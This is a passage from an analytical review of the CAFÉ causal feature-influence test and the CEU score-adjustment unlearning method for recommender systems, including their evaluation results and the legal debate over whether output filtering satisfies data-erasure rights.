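When the causal graph included a false arrow from the feature to an input the control models use, CAFÉ wrongly flagged 93% of the controls on Insurance and 80% on ALARM. When a fifth of the arrows were randomly added, deleted or reversed, it wrongly flagged 27% and 40%. The ranking of features remained almost as accurate, at 0.89 or higher, but the errors in the estimated effects roughly doubled.

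Missing arrows are more dangerous because they can hide an effect. Mazhar and Galhotra deleted the arrow from the feature to the input it influences most, and CAFÉ still detected every model that depended on the feature. On Adult, it also detected them all when up to a fifth of the arrows were deleted. They conclude that a user who is unsure about an arrow should include it.

This advice is sound, but the results are less reassuring for the bank. In the two simulated networks, the feature reached the model along 66 and 47 paths, so closing one left many others. The loan example has only one path, through commuting distance. If the bank omits that arrow, CAFÉ will report no influence. A bank that wants to pass has a reason to omit it, so an outside auditor would have to check the graph as well as the test result. For inputs the bank computes itself, the auditor could determine the arrows from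 the program code.

Besides the graph, a user has to decide which paths from the feature to forbid. CAFÉ treats them all as forbidden. But the bank's policy might protect a sensitive address and still allow the use of commuting distance, in which case retraining without the column would be enough. Work on fairness often makes such exceptions, allowing an attribute to act along some paths. A user could apply such a rule using the measurements for separate paths, but not using the pass or fail verdict.

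In another respect the criterion is lenient, because it concerns only predictions. Mazhar and Galhotra trained a network on chest X-rays in which the hospital had no effect on the predictions but shared a cause with the style of the scanner. CAFÉ correctly reported no influence. A simple classifier could still identify the hospital from the network's features fairly well, so the same model would have failed a test of its internal representations. CAFÉ gives the relevant answer when the aim is to keep the hospital from affecting a diagnosis, but not when the aim is to prevent anyone from extracting the hospital from the model.

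### Forgetting a click by changing the scores

CEU, an October 2026 method by Zhang and colleagues, leaves all the model's parameters unchanged. It's designed for online shops and similar services that rent a recommendation model from a cloud provider and receive its scores but can't alter it. For example, a user who clicked on a horror film by accident may want the service to disregard the click.

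CEU tries to approximate the result of retraining, do(H := H_r), by an intervention close to the output:

1. For each film near the top of the user's list, the provider searches for the smallest reduction in her click history that would push the film out of her recommendations. Every past click gets a weight w, from 0 if the search keeps it in full to 1 if the search switches it off.
2. The service looks up the weight of the forgotten click for each film and lowers the film's score:

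```
new score  =  old score × (1 − α · w)
```

3. It sorts the films again by their new scores.

The constant α controls the strength of the penalty. With α = 1, a horror film with a score of 8 and a weight of 0.5 drops to 4. A comedy that didn't depend on the click keeps its score of 6 and moves ahead of it.

In the causal graph for CEU, Zhang and colleagues replace the arrow from the model to the output with one from the explanation (the weights). The formula doesn't make this change, because the new score is a multiple of the old one and the model still determines it.

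The provider calculates the weights with the parameters frozen, so they show how the existing model would respond if the click were missing from the history it reads, not what a model retrained without the click would recommend. The same difference between input and training data caused trouble in CaMU's graph. The weights also don't measure the size of an effect. If two clicks support a film about equally, the smallest sufficient change may switch off only one of them, and forgetting the other then alters nothing.

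More importantly, CEU adjusts only the recommendation list of the user who made the request. Recommendation systems also learn from each person's clicks what to show others, and CEU removes none of this cross-influence.

### What CEU achieves

Zhang and colleagues tested CEU with two recommendation models, BPR and LightGCN. The table shows the *hit rate* after they removed 1% of the interactions. The hit rate is how often the top ten recommendations include something the user chose. MovieLens and Netflix are collections of film ratings, and GNNDelete is one of six earlier unlearning methods in the comparison.

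| | MovieLens, BPR | MovieLens, LightGCN | Netflix, BPR | Netflix, LightGCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Original model** | 75.2% | 76.8% | 85.5% | 86.5% |
| **Retrained model** | 74.2% | 76.5% | 78.1% | 81.2% |
| **CEU** | 73.7% | 75.8% | 85.3% | 86.3% |
| **GNNDelete** | 60.9% | 51.4% | 75.2% | 54.7% |

Zhang and colleagues rank CEU first because it keeps the recommendations useful in every case. On Netflix, however, it is within 0.2 points of the original model and 5 to 7 points from the retrained one. With BPR, GNNDelete comes closer to the retrained model. A high hit rate is good for users, but it doesn't show that the method has reproduced the effect of deletion.

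The retrained Netflix model is a doubtful reference because it lost 7.5 points after 1% of the data was deleted, which is a surprisingly large drop. Retraining BPR took 528 seconds on Netflix and 1,935 on MovieLens, even though MovieLens has less than half as many interactions. Training could stop early once validation results stopped improving, so the Netflix run may have ended too soon.

The evidence of forgetting comes from a membership inference attack, where random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The attack was right at least 95% of the time against the original models and between 48% and 85% of the time against CEU. Its accuracy against CEU was sometimes higher and sometimes lower than against the retrained model, with an average difference of about 14 percentage points. In the worst case, with BPR on a small set of film ratings, the attack was right 85% of the time against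 CEU and 54% against the retrained model. Zhang and colleagues also conclude that CEU forgets better than earlier methods, but their attack results don't cover those methods.

A more basic problem is that Zhang and colleagues give the attacker both the original and the adjusted scores. The attacker could ignore the adjusted scores and do as well as it would against the original model. Accuracies near 50% therefore mean that this attack made poor use of information that was still available.

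In an ablation of CEU, the researchers applied the penalties at random instead of using the weights. Ranking quality fell by about a fifth, compared with 0.4% for the full method with LightGCN. The attack's accuracy fell to about 48%, which the researchers rightly dismiss as a side effect of the ruined ranking. The weights clearly help CEU choose which scores to change.

CEU's clearest advantage is its speed. Processing a request took 0.3 to 6.4 seconds, while retraining took 142 to 4,209 seconds. Calculating the weights takes another 3 to 10 seconds per user, and can be done in advance or when the request arrives.

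### Whether changed behaviour amounts to deletion

A user who clicked on something by accident may only want better recommendations. If she demands erasure under the General Data Protection Regulation, it is harder to argue that CEU satisfies her request, because the click still shapes the parameters and the provider still has the original scores. To keep lowering the right scores in new lists, the service must also keep a record of which click to forget.

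In *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects' rights* (2026), the French data protection authority, CNIL, calls retraining the most effective response when a model contains personal data. Where retraining would be disproportionate, CNIL recommends filtering the model's outputs, which addresses some effects "without deleting data from the model itself". An organisation that uses a filter has to show that it is effective and that people can't get around it. Organisations can also use a filter until the next scheduled retraining.

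CNIL weighs the cost of retraining against the harm to the person. If a public figure asks a language-model developer to erase her data, the developer may in principle refuse because of that cost. If an insurer's model reveals someone's claim settlement, the insurer must in principle offer a solution. CNIL also prefers general rules against revealing personal data to a list of people who have objected, because a list needs protection and can change the outputs in ways that identify the people on it. CEU works from individual requests, so it resembles such a list.

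Legal opinion is divided on how much a person can demand. Graßhoff, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Models in the dark*, contrast CNIL's position with an argument by Juliussen and co-workers that the regulation gives people a right to full retraining. Graßhoff and colleagues see filters as little more than an emergency measure, because filters don't erase anything and users have often circumvented them. They also point out that companies adapt and redistribute models, so personal data can spread to many later versions. A filter on one service doesn't affect those copies. If CEU's provider rents the same model to other services, those services will still receive the unadjusted scores.

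Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026), in *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning*, defend the opposite view. They would rather have a model that trained on a person's data and is certified not to reveal them than one that never trained on them but might reveal them anyway. Their proposed standard sets two limits on the outputs and makes no reference to a retrained model:

```
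P(acceptable output on retained kinds of data)       ≥  1 − α
P(unacceptable output on forgotten kinds of data)    ≥  β
```

In the simplest case, an acceptable output is a correct answer, and the model must give few enough correct answers about what it was supposed to forget. A developer can achieve this by changing the model's parameters, filtering its outputs, or both.

Their best argument is that retraining can't prevent every unwanted output. They prompted an image generator trained on openly licensed pictures to draw SpongeBob, and it produced recognisable pictures of him although, they report, the training data contained none. Retraining without pictures of SpongeBob therefore wouldn't help a copyright holder who wants the generator to stop producing them. That request is about outputs, so an output limit is the right standard for it.

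Alkhatib and colleagues argue less convincingly that retrain equivalence guarantees nothing about behaviour. They show that tiny changes to the parameters can alter the outputs drastically. In five image networks, flipping the signs of some weights changed the parameters by at most 2% but lowered accuracy by 12 to 82 points. However, the (ε, δ) definition limits how much unlearning and retraining can differ in their probability of producing a model from any given set, such as all models that reveal a certain address, rather than the distance between parameters. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, unlearning can produce such a model at most about 11% more often than retraining does. The definition therefore does guarantee something about behaviour, though only relative to the retrained model.

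An output limit also can't replace untraining. With β = 0.95, the cat classifier would have to mislabel at least 95% of black cats, although a classifier never trained on black cats would label 70% of them correctly. By the standard of untraining, the limit therefore removes far too much. Alkhatib and colleagues concede that limiting outputs may not satisfy data-protection law, which regulates how organisations use personal data as well as what their models reveal. They suggest protecting data at the parameter level as well as controlling outputs.
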